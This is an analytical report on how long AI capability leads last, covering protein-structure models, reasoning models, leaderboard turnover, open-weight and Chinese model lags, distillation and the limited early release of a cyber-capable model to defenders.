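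Baek and her colleagues worked in David Baker's group at the University of Washington, which had come second in the 2020 contest. They tried many combinations of the five features. A two-track network clearly beat the group's contest entry. A three-track network, which they called RoseTTAFold, did better still; its third track kept a working three-dimensional model throughout. In a separate blind test in May and June 2021, RoseTTAFold beat every other public prediction server on 69 medium and hard proteins.

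RoseTTAFold was still less accurate than AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimated from the paper's chart that RoseTTAFold's average TM-score on the 2020 contest proteins was 80.3%, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. TM-score is another measure of how closely two shapes match. Epoch AI also estimated that RoseTTAFold used roughly half as much computing for training, and Baek and colleagues thought their hardware's limited memory might explain some of the gap in accuracy.

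The group released RoseTTAFold in June 2021 and published its paper on 15 July. DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's method and code the same day, so anyone could run it. Nobody knows how long rivals would have needed to match AlphaFold 2 unaided. They would have needed at least the seven and a half months between the contest and publication, though RoseTTAFold had come fairly close by then.

### AlphaFold 3 and its imitators

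DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024. It predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including drugs. *Nature* published the paper without the code. Researchers got a web server for non-commercial use and pseudocode, a step-by-step description of the program that a computer can't run. Hundreds of scientists signed a letter of protest saying that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take "months of effort", according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). DeepMind released the code on 11 November 2024, for non-commercial use only, and gave out the trained parameters on request.

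Rivals had already rebuilt much of AlphaFold 3. The start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September 2024. It succeeded about 77% of the time on a test of placing small molecules on proteins, which by the company's account matched AlphaFold 3 (IntuitionLabs' *Comparing AI Biology Foundation Models* repeats the figure). A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a fully open model, Boltz-1, on 20 November. The protesters had said that rebuilding AlphaFold 3 would take "months", and it took four to six.

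Rivals matched AlphaFold 3 on small molecules, but matching it on antibodies, the immune proteins behind many modern drugs, was much harder. Isomorphic Labs (2026) tested a newer system of its own on 334 complexes of an antibody and its target. It made high-quality predictions 2.3 times as often as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as often as Boltz-2, the 2025 successor to Boltz-1. AlphaFold 3 thus made them nearly nine times as often as an open model released a year later. Isomorphic Labs had an interest in the result and chose the test, but the gap is too large to be explained by that alone.

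Open models passed AlphaFold 3 on antibodies in 2026. Tamarind Bio, a company that offers such models to drug developers, tested three of them on two sets of complexes in *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3*. The table gives the share of predictions that were at least acceptable. The second set is stricter because it includes only complexes published after the models' training data ends.

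| Model | First set | Stricter set |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 47.9% | 60.9% |
| ESMFold2 | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| Protenix-v2 | 67.1% | 58.2% |
| OpenDDE | 76.1% | 64.5% |

Tamarind Bio ran the new models itself but took AlphaFold 3's scores from earlier publications, so small differences mean little. It had been sceptical because many earlier claims to match AlphaFold 3 had failed when others checked them. AlphaFold 3's lead therefore lasted about four months on small molecules and about two years on antibodies.

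### A successor kept private

Isomorphic Labs announced that newer system, IsoDDE, on 10 February 2026 and has kept it private. Its 27-page report gives many scores but very little detail about the method. On the hardest part of a test with unfamiliar drug-like molecules, IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, AlQuraishi, who works on open versions of AlphaFold, called IsoDDE a major advance but added that "we know nothing of the details."

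OpenDDE, from Aureka AI Research, followed in July 2026. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (Hua, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first openly licensed model to reach IsoDDE's level. The paper's own chart still shows IsoDDE ahead on antibodies, and the paper does not claim that OpenDDE matches it on small molecules. IsoDDE also predicts how strongly a drug will bind to its target, and in November 2026 it still had the highest reported scores on several tests of this, according to *STORM* (2026). Outsiders can't check whether those scores come from a better method or better data, because IsoDDE's developer has not disclosed its training data. A rival came close to IsoDDE on antibodies within five months, but IsoDDE's lead in predicting binding strength has lasted at least nine.

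### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. On a hard mathematics problem, it may try one approach, find a mistake and start again. Developers train it partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems whose answers a computer can check and becomes more likely to use the kinds of steps that led to correct answers.

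OpenAI announced the first such model, o1, on 12 September 2024. It said it had used reinforcement learning, and that results improved with more of this training and with more time to think. It did not reveal the training data, the algorithm or the model's size. It also showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, which made distillation harder.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, previewed a reasoning model in November. Alibaba followed later that month and Google in December. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, together with its trained parameters and a paper describing the method. The table compares the R1 and o1 scores that DeepSeek reported.

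| Test | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH, a broader set of mathematics problems | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 75.7% | 71.5% |

The science gap amounts to about eight questions out of 198, which could be chance. R1 caught up with o1 a little over four months after OpenAI published the full model's scores in September, although customers had only a preview until December. OpenAI was still ahead, because it had announced a stronger model, o3, a few weeks before R1's release, as Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*.

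DeepSeek may also have used much less computation for training. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ arithmetic operations. Its speculative guess for o1 is ten times as many, $4 \times 10^{25}$, which assumes that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o and that the additional training took relatively little computation. Neither figure includes each company's earlier experiments. OpenAI also alleged, without publishing evidence, that DeepSeek had distilled GPT-4o.

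### The four-minute mile

Epoch AI suggests that a "four minute mile" effect may partly explain such quick followers. Once one laboratory makes a breakthrough, others know that it is possible and work on repeating it. The name comes from Roger Bannister, who in May 1954 became the first person to run a mile in under four minutes. John Landy beat his time 46 days later. But Landy had already run several miles in about 4 minutes 2 seconds, so he might have broken four minutes that summer anyway. It is similarly hard to tell whether the effect explains quick followers in AI, because a rival that was already close would have caught up quickly without it.

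AlphaFold 2 is the better evidence that a demonstration helps. In 2018 AlQuraishi expected programs to need about ten more years to get nearly all the details right. After the 2020 contest he wrote in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that researchers hadn't known the problem could be solved until AlphaFold 2. Baker's group then made a large advance within months, using mostly the same public data as before. Rivals already had some of the pieces. AlQuraishi had built an early program that trained the whole process together, and his group had spent two years on networks that adjust atoms directly in three dimensions. From DeepMind's talk, they learned that these ideas worked and which others to combine them with. Because the talk revealed more than the result, it's impossible to say how much of RoseTTAFold's progress came from the scores and how much from the five features.

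In o1's case the rivals were probably closer. DeepSeek had published GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1, in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1. Epoch AI has also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic rebuilt the method within about two weeks. If that is true, Anthropic must have had most of it already, since two weeks is hardly enough to design and train such a model from scratch. Yet at least three companies released their first reasoning models soon after o1, within about three months of each other, which suggests that o1 prompted them to invest. Most likely, rivals had the ingredients and learned from OpenAI's results that they were worth spending heavily on.

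OpenDDE seems to have relied less on the system it followed, IsoDDE. Its developers spent five weeks preparing data and seven weeks training, which leaves two or three months after IsoDDE's announcement for everything else. They used public data recipes and an enlarged version of AlphaFold 3's network, and when they compared several models, accuracy on antibodies mostly rose with more training. A well-funded team could have reached that result without hearing of IsoDDE.

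If rivals mainly need to know that an approach works, a leader that hides its method but announces its results protects little of its lead. It would have to hide the results too. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before September 2024. Until then, rivals had no public results to react to, so any time OpenAI waited adds to its four-month lead over DeepSeek.

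## Language models since GPT-4

DeepSeek took a little over four months to match o1, but one case is weak evidence of how long leads usually last. Testers have now scored hundreds of language models on shared benchmarks, so many leads can be measured in the same way. The best models from rival American companies pass one another within weeks or a few months. Chinese and open-weight models are roughly three to ten months behind, depending on the test.

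Early leads were longer, at least in public. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, and outside researchers could not download a model of the same size until Meta released OPT-175B 23 months later. *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models* (Ben Cottier, 2022) concluded that followers were held back mainly by the cost of computing and a shortage of engineering skill. But DeepMind finished training Gopher, which did better than GPT-3 on most tests, in December 2020, only about seven months after GPT-3 was published. DeepMind announced Gopher a year later, so few people outside the company knew that a rival had already caught up.

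### Time at the top since GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and the model stayed at the top of the ECI for about twelve months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The second-longest run was o1's, which lasted 104 days on Epoch AI's dates, from OpenAI's release of the full version on 17 December 2024 until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed it on 31 March 2025. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of leader since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

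That median includes cases where a developer overtook its own model. The table shows those cases separately for recent leaders, using Epoch AI's scores from May 2026 and the release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June.

| Leading model | Released | Days until any model passed it | Days until another company's model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 Nov 2025 | 23 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 11 Dec 2025 | 56 | 56 |
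| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 5 Feb 2026 | 14 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 19 Feb 2026 | 14 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 Mar 2026 | 49 | 96 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 23 Apr 2026 | 47 | 47 |

OpenAI held first place for 166 of the 180 days between the releases of GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Fable 5, much longer than any single one of its models did. The last column is a better guide to how long OpenAI could have paused without losing the lead. After each release, a rival took between two weeks and about three months to pass OpenAI's score.

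Some of these changes are probably noise. Each new leader beat the last by less than two points, while the 90% intervals around the scores are ten to thirteen points wide. The order can also change without any new release. ProPakistani reported in June that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place by one point. Refits of the index then put GPT-5.5 Pro first, and later Claude Fable 5 again.

The leading models were still close in the autumn. On 23 October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had 169 points, GPT-6.1 Sol had 168, and Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 had 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Three points equal about eleven weeks of progress at the recent rate. Google was much further behind in early September, when it released Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 157. Flash models are Google's smaller ones, so part of the nine-point jump to Argon came from releasing a bigger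 model.

In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) find the same crowding on LM Arena, where users vote between two models' answers. To explain it, they model each company as dividing its spending among abilities such as coding and mathematics to win as many comparisons as possible. If returns diminish, the next improvement costs the leader more than it costs a rival further back, so the gap closes. In their data, companies improved most where they trailed but kept their strengths. A company can therefore lose its overall lead and still be ahead in one field.

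Customers leave an overtaken model quickly. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch models by changing one line of text. After its launch period, a frontier model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks, and newer models from rival companies took about four fifths of what it lost. A model's share of use halved in nine weeks for programming and in seven months for role-play. It did not decline for translation, perhaps because older models already translate well enough.

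These figures come from customers who can leave easily, and large companies with long contracts probably move more slowly. The market grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier model's first year, so the median model still on sale after a year earned only 8% less than before. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the ability a developer carries into its next models loses about 40 to 50% of its value a year, much less than any single model loses.

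### How far behind Chinese and open-weight models are

Every model to lead the ECI from 2023 to 2025 came from the United States, and so did the top five in October 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. For each day, it measured the time since the leading US model last scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. The 14-month maximum is the time from GPT-4's release until a Chinese model passed it in May 2024.

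Those data stop in December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3. In Epoch AI's May 2026 scores, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is about a point ahead of o3. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, just over nine months after o3 became available.

The estimated lag is shorter for open-weight models than for Chinese models, partly because Meta's open models were ahead of the Chinese ones until mid-2024. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average open-weight lag since January 2023 at three months, or about seven points. For January to May 2026 the average was four months and eight points.

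The four-month figure also depends on a generous definition of a tie. Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the benchmark scores and refitted the index each time. An open model counted as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the refits, so a model that was probably weaker could still count as level. The strict rule requires a higher score and gives six months. That is probably closer to the truth, since the frontier has recently taken about seven months to gain eight points.

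The analysis of 17 benchmarks, which found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, used a different method. It set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. The lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

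The figure from private benchmarks may be somewhat too high. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and these versions sometimes perform worse than the originals. OpenAI had access to part of one private benchmark, FrontierMath, which could have raised the closed models' scores. The benchmarks also didn't test every model, so the analysts, with help from Claude, had to judge which gaps to count. But tuning probably makes the figure from public benchmarks too low.

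More recent estimates fall within the same range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a furniture assembly test in September 2026, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for cybersecurity. The latest estimate, in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, another scale that combines many tests. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, had 323 and was 177 days behind.

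| Followers | Period | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 2023 to Dec 2025 | ECI | 7 months |
| Open-weight models | Jan 2023 to Oct 2025 | ECI | 3 months |
| Open-weight models | Jan to May 2026 | ECI | 4 months, or 6 on the strict rule |
| Open-weight models | 2026 | 9 public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Open-weight models | 2026 | 8 private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| Open-weight models | Sep 2026 | Furniture assembly | about 7 months |
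| Best Chinese open model | 3 Dec 2026 | Progress Index | 3 months |
| Best American open model | 3 Dec 2026 | Progress Index | 6 months |

The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its trained parameters on 4 November, and the lag has grown by a day each day since. Measuring only on release days therefore makes followers look closer than averaging over all days does. The lag depends on the choice of index as well. Raschka puts Kimi K3 95 days behind at release, while the ECI comparison gave 4.4 to 5.3 months.

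Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue against using a single set of benchmarks to compare models from different years, because each benchmark is a product of its time. They also think that recent open models, such as Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast, whereas hardly anyone used DeepSeek-R1 for valuable work. Epoch AI's researchers got a result less favourable to open models when they gave six models 11 tasks from their own jobs. Mantell and Stewart report that the open models struggled even with well-defined tasks, where the closed models did best. The test was small, with one attempt per task, but tuning to public benchmarks could not have helped the models much.

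### How followers catch up

Chinese and open-model developers mostly have much less computing power than the leaders. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI considers whether they can make up for a tenfold shortage by inventing better methods, by benefiting from spillover, or by using distillation. Any of these narrows the gap only if it helps the developer with less computing power more than the leader, because the gap stays tenfold if both become twice as efficient.

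Epoch AI concludes that poorer developers probably invent new methods more slowly than the leaders. Testing ideas takes computing power, and AI companies use most of theirs for experiments. Some inventions, such as the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, also help more as training runs get bigger. Richer companies can also pay researchers more, and junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for the cost of living. However, scarcity gives poorer developers a reason to look for efficient methods. DeepSeek's inventions include the GRPO training algorithm and a form of attention that needs less computation. A leader may also be less willing to try a risky idea in a training run that costs many times more than a poorer developer's.

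Spillover lets followers learn what works without having to discover it themselves, and the quick imitations of AlphaFold 2 and o1 suggest that it can be fast. But MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, which they probably wouldn't do if they could simply copy the leaders' methods. Leaders can also hire staff from open-model developers.

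Distillation mainly helps the follower. The clearest evidence comes from DeepSeek, which used R1's outputs to train smaller models built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The table shows these models' scores on the three tests that DeepSeek used to compare R1 with o1. Active parameters are the ones a model uses at any one time.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
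| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, small | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Without distillation, a developer would need hundreds of times as much pretraining compute, or more, to reach the same MATH scores, but only several times as much to reach the same GPQA scores. This suggests that distillation transfers some skills much better than others, and the table shows that small models lose much of the harder skills.

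Savings on a broad range of tasks are probably closer to the GPQA figure. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much data. Distillation was only one part of its training, so sixfold is an upper limit on the saving from distillation. Distillation also needs little data. About 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

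However, distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than on other tasks, and a leading developer can choose not to release its best model publicly. Developers probably also still need to do their own large-scale reinforcement learning to build a strong reasoning model.

Epoch AI therefore doubts that poorer developers can fully make up a tenfold gap without a breakthrough. It thinks the capability lag has stayed fairly steady because the gap in computing power has too. US export controls on chips and the leaders' new data centres could widen the gap in computing power over the next two or three years. Smuggled chips, rented computers and China's own chip industry could narrow it later. The leaders can also speed up their research by running more copies of the best AI systems, which would lengthen their lead even if the ratio of computing power stayed the same.

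### The dispute over distillation

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique during July talks with the US.

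An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The technical evidence better supports the second view, because distillation seems to save several-fold rather than tenfold and Chinese companies have clearly invented useful methods themselves. But that evidence comes from published experiments, and a company collecting outputs at industrial scale might gain more from them.

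Raschka's comparison is more weak evidence that distillation matters a lot. The best Chinese open model is about three months ahead of the best American one, and an American company would probably find it harder to get away with breaking its rivals' terms by distilling their models. But the gap could also exist because Moonshot is better than Amazon at training models, and one model from each country isn't enough to tell.

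### The falling cost of reaching a fixed level

Followers also benefit because reaching any given level of capability takes less and less computation, in language models as in Go. In Epoch AI's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0 and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scores 142.2. DeepSeek's model came out three months later and took about an eighth as much computation to train.

A 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold each year from 2012 to 2023. It covered only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. A later analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 estimated a decline of about 60-fold a year. For each threshold on an index of benchmark scores, it listed the models that had reached the threshold with less computation than any before, then fitted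 a line to the decline in that minimum. The 60-fold figure is an average of the slopes, weighted subjectively. The median slope was about 16-fold a year.

Critics pointed out that the estimates ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, depending on the threshold. They suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, made the starting points look too expensive and the later savings too large. Without those models, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, so one critic withdrew that objection.

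Other objections still hold. Later models may be better tuned to the benchmarks. Many are reasoning models, which need less computation to train but more to run. And closed models such as o1 are missing from the data, because nobody outside the companies that built them knows how much computation they took.

The two sides ended up closer than the headline figure suggests. The analyst's overall guess was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. The critic who had withdrawn the objection predicted that matching one DeepSeek model would take about a thirteenth as much computation a year later. Both thought the older threefold estimate was too low. The table shows what each rate would mean for a rival with a tenth of the leader's training compute.

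| Yearly fall in computation needed | Time until a tenth is enough |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months |
| 13-fold | 11 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months |

The compute needed to match a fixed model seems most likely to fall 13- to 20-fold per year, so a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would match that model in about nine to eleven months. Spillover and distillation already contribute to these rates, so they would not shorten the time further. The estimate also depends on which leader the rival is chasing. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that xAI used $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train Grok 4, and Kimi K2.5 beat Grok 4's score less than seven months later with about an 86th of that compute. But Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, and a more efficient leader would be harder to match with so much less compute.

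The price of using a model of a given quality also falls, though more slowly. Zhang and colleagues find that quality-adjusted prices fell by about 70% a year, mostly because of new models rather than price cuts on existing ones. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

### Models that outsiders have not seen

All of these lags are measured from public releases. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it, so GPT-4 was ahead for about a year and a half unless a rival had an equally good unreleased model, as sometimes happens (Gopher is an example).

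In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, giving outsiders a rare look at two private systems at once. The hypothesis holds that the time needed to solve the hardest cases of 3-SAT, a version of the satisfiability problem, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI published its refutation, found by its AI, on 26 October. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, Anthropic wrote that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. By that account, the model found it ten days before OpenAI published, so Anthropic cannot have copied the proof. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* reports that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days of OpenAI's release.

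In early December the two companies jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first and are withholding their methods.

Two such coincidences within six weeks are good evidence that neither company was far ahead of the other in mathematics. If one had been a year ahead, it would probably have found these results long before its rival. The coincidences are weaker evidence about the exact size of the gap, because two models can both be strong enough to refute the hypothesis even if one is much stronger. The companies may also have started at different times or used very different amounts of computing.

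The discoveries may not have been fully independent either. Researchers at Anthropic or OpenAI could have heard that the other company was making progress on the problem, and such a rumour might be enough to make a company try. The cryptography announcement is even harder to interpret because the companies named no algorithms. Outsiders can't tell whether the companies found the same weaknesses, or which company found its weaknesses first.

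Neither case provides much evidence about developers further behind. The closest followers may also have unreleased models, so Moonshot or Google could be nearer to the private frontier than their public models suggest. The cryptographic weaknesses may eventually provide a better test. Rivals now know the weaknesses exist but have no published method to copy, so the time until a third developer finds them would directly measure how long a private lead lasts.

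## Claude Mythos Preview, a lead used to give defenders time

On 7 April 2026, eight months before Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their cryptographic findings, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could fix their systems first. This is the clearest recent case of a developer using a capability lead to improve safety.

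About 50 partners had access to Claude Mythos Preview at first, according to Davison's *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (2026), and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this "differential access," in which some users get a capability earlier than others.

A cyberattack usually needs a flaw in software, called a vulnerability, and a way to take advantage of it, called an exploit. A defender has to find the flaw, write a fix and get users to install it. The last step is often slow. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that most attacks use known flaws that companies haven't patched, because IT teams have to test updates and often take systems offline to install them. A head start of a few weeks therefore helps defenders less than it might seem.

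Anthropic estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*.

### GPT-5.5 and the two versions of Mythos Preview

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview and most of its later rivals. One of its tests, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. The table shows the main results up to the summer.

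| Model | Results published | Finished, out of 10 tries | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | April | 3 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 30 April | 2 | about 22 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 13 May | 6 | – |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July | 1 | 17 |

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On a separate set of expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI had given Mythos Preview 73% in its April report, so that model's own score changed by 4.4 points, more than the 2.8 points between the two models.

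Willison (2026) noted that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos Preview, was already generally available. Axios concluded that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected. Judged by these results alone, Anthropic's lead lasted 16 days, though the company had estimated at least six months.

But AISI had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published on 13 May, a later version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 tries, while GPT-5.5 finished it in 3. The later version also finished a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 tries, which no model had done before. Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) described this as the model gaining new capabilities, but according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Glasswing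 partners had used the later version since 7 April. GPT-5.5 therefore never matched the model the partners had.

Epoch AI also built a cybersecurity version of its Capabilities Index from about fifteen benchmarks. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The intervals overlap, but Mythos Preview also did better in the direct comparison on The Last Ones. Some older benchmarks didn't show the difference because both models scored close to the maximum.

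By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was ahead of Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 on 9 June and described it as only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. Anthropic's lead over its closest rival therefore lasted more than 16 days but less than four months, which is in line with how quickly American companies overtake one another in general ability.

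Anthropic also shortened the exclusive period itself. According to the explainer *Claude Mythos*, Anthropic said on 22 May that it expected to bring models of this class to all customers within weeks. It released Claude Fable 5, with safeguards, on the same day as Mythos 5, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview.

### When open models caught up

An open-weight model matters more to defenders than a closed rival does. OpenAI can monitor its customers, refuse requests and withdraw a model, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, and users can remove its safeguards. AISI therefore treats the lag between closed and open models as preparation time.

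In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put this lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. On short tasks, the best open model at the time, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months before it, and on simulated attacks it matched one released almost seven months before it. AISI considers the simulated-attack comparison weaker because it has few such simulations, and it thinks its testing slightly understated the open models' abilities. Epoch AI's October estimate of 6 to 7 months, based on the newer GLM-5.3, is at the top of AISI's range.

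A lag of this size matters because progress is fast. In February, AISI estimated that the length of tasks that models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model seven months behind can handle tasks only about a third as long.

AISI warned that its July estimate did not predict whether open models would match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, since GLM-5.2 had only caught up with models from before those jumps. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that the next open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, finished The Last Ones once in ten tries, little more than three months after AISI reported the first success by any model. But Kimi K3 got 17 steps into the attack on average, while the best US models reached 28.5. On a test of 41 browser flaws, it never achieved full control of the target,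 while the best models did so on 20.

Moonshot's next model did much better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) reported that the two models performed about equally on three new simulated attacks with stronger defences. Neither finished AISI's hardest simulation. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot said it had reduced the model's hacking ability before publishing it, but any such reduction still left it level with the best closed models of June.

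Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters about five months after Mythos 5 came out and just under seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AISI concludes that open models' lag has broadly held, which means open models also jumped ahead of the trend. If Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend and open models had stayed 4 to 7 months behind it, open models would have needed 11 to 14 months to reach Mythos Preview's level.

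This comparison mixes two different sets of tests, and Kimi K3.1 Pro may still be behind at writing exploits, where Kimi K3 was weakest. Still, the leader's large jump probably gave defenders little extra time. Anthropic's estimate of six to 18 months was far too long for OpenAI, but its lower end was about right for open models.

### What defenders did with the time

Software companies disclosed many more serious flaws after April. Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity flaws that 21 notable organisations published each month. The monthly record before Mythos Preview was about 490, and the count rose to about 1,550 in June and about 2,500 in July.

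Much of this increase probably came from Glasswing and a similar OpenAI effort, but it doesn't show how much Mythos Preview contributed, because companies also spent far more money searching for flaws. Epoch AI's June review found clear evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than older models at writing exploits, but could not tell whether it found more flaws than they would have with the same budget. The start-up AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased. If so, defenders could have fixed many of them without anyone having a lead, provided someone had paid for the search.

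The partners' own reports are more favourable. Palo Alto Networks said that Mythos Preview and other leading models did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Mozilla rated Mythos Preview as good as elite human researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. Cloudflare and the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, noticed that it raised few false alarms, which saves time because a person has to check each report. But partners had some reason to speak well of a programme they had joined, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

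Fixing flaws took much longer than finding them. Anthropic said when it announced the model that over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. It later set up a public ledger of flaws it reports to open-source projects. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares two versions of that ledger.

| | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
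| Total findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Made public | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,670 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Fixed | 202 | 217 |

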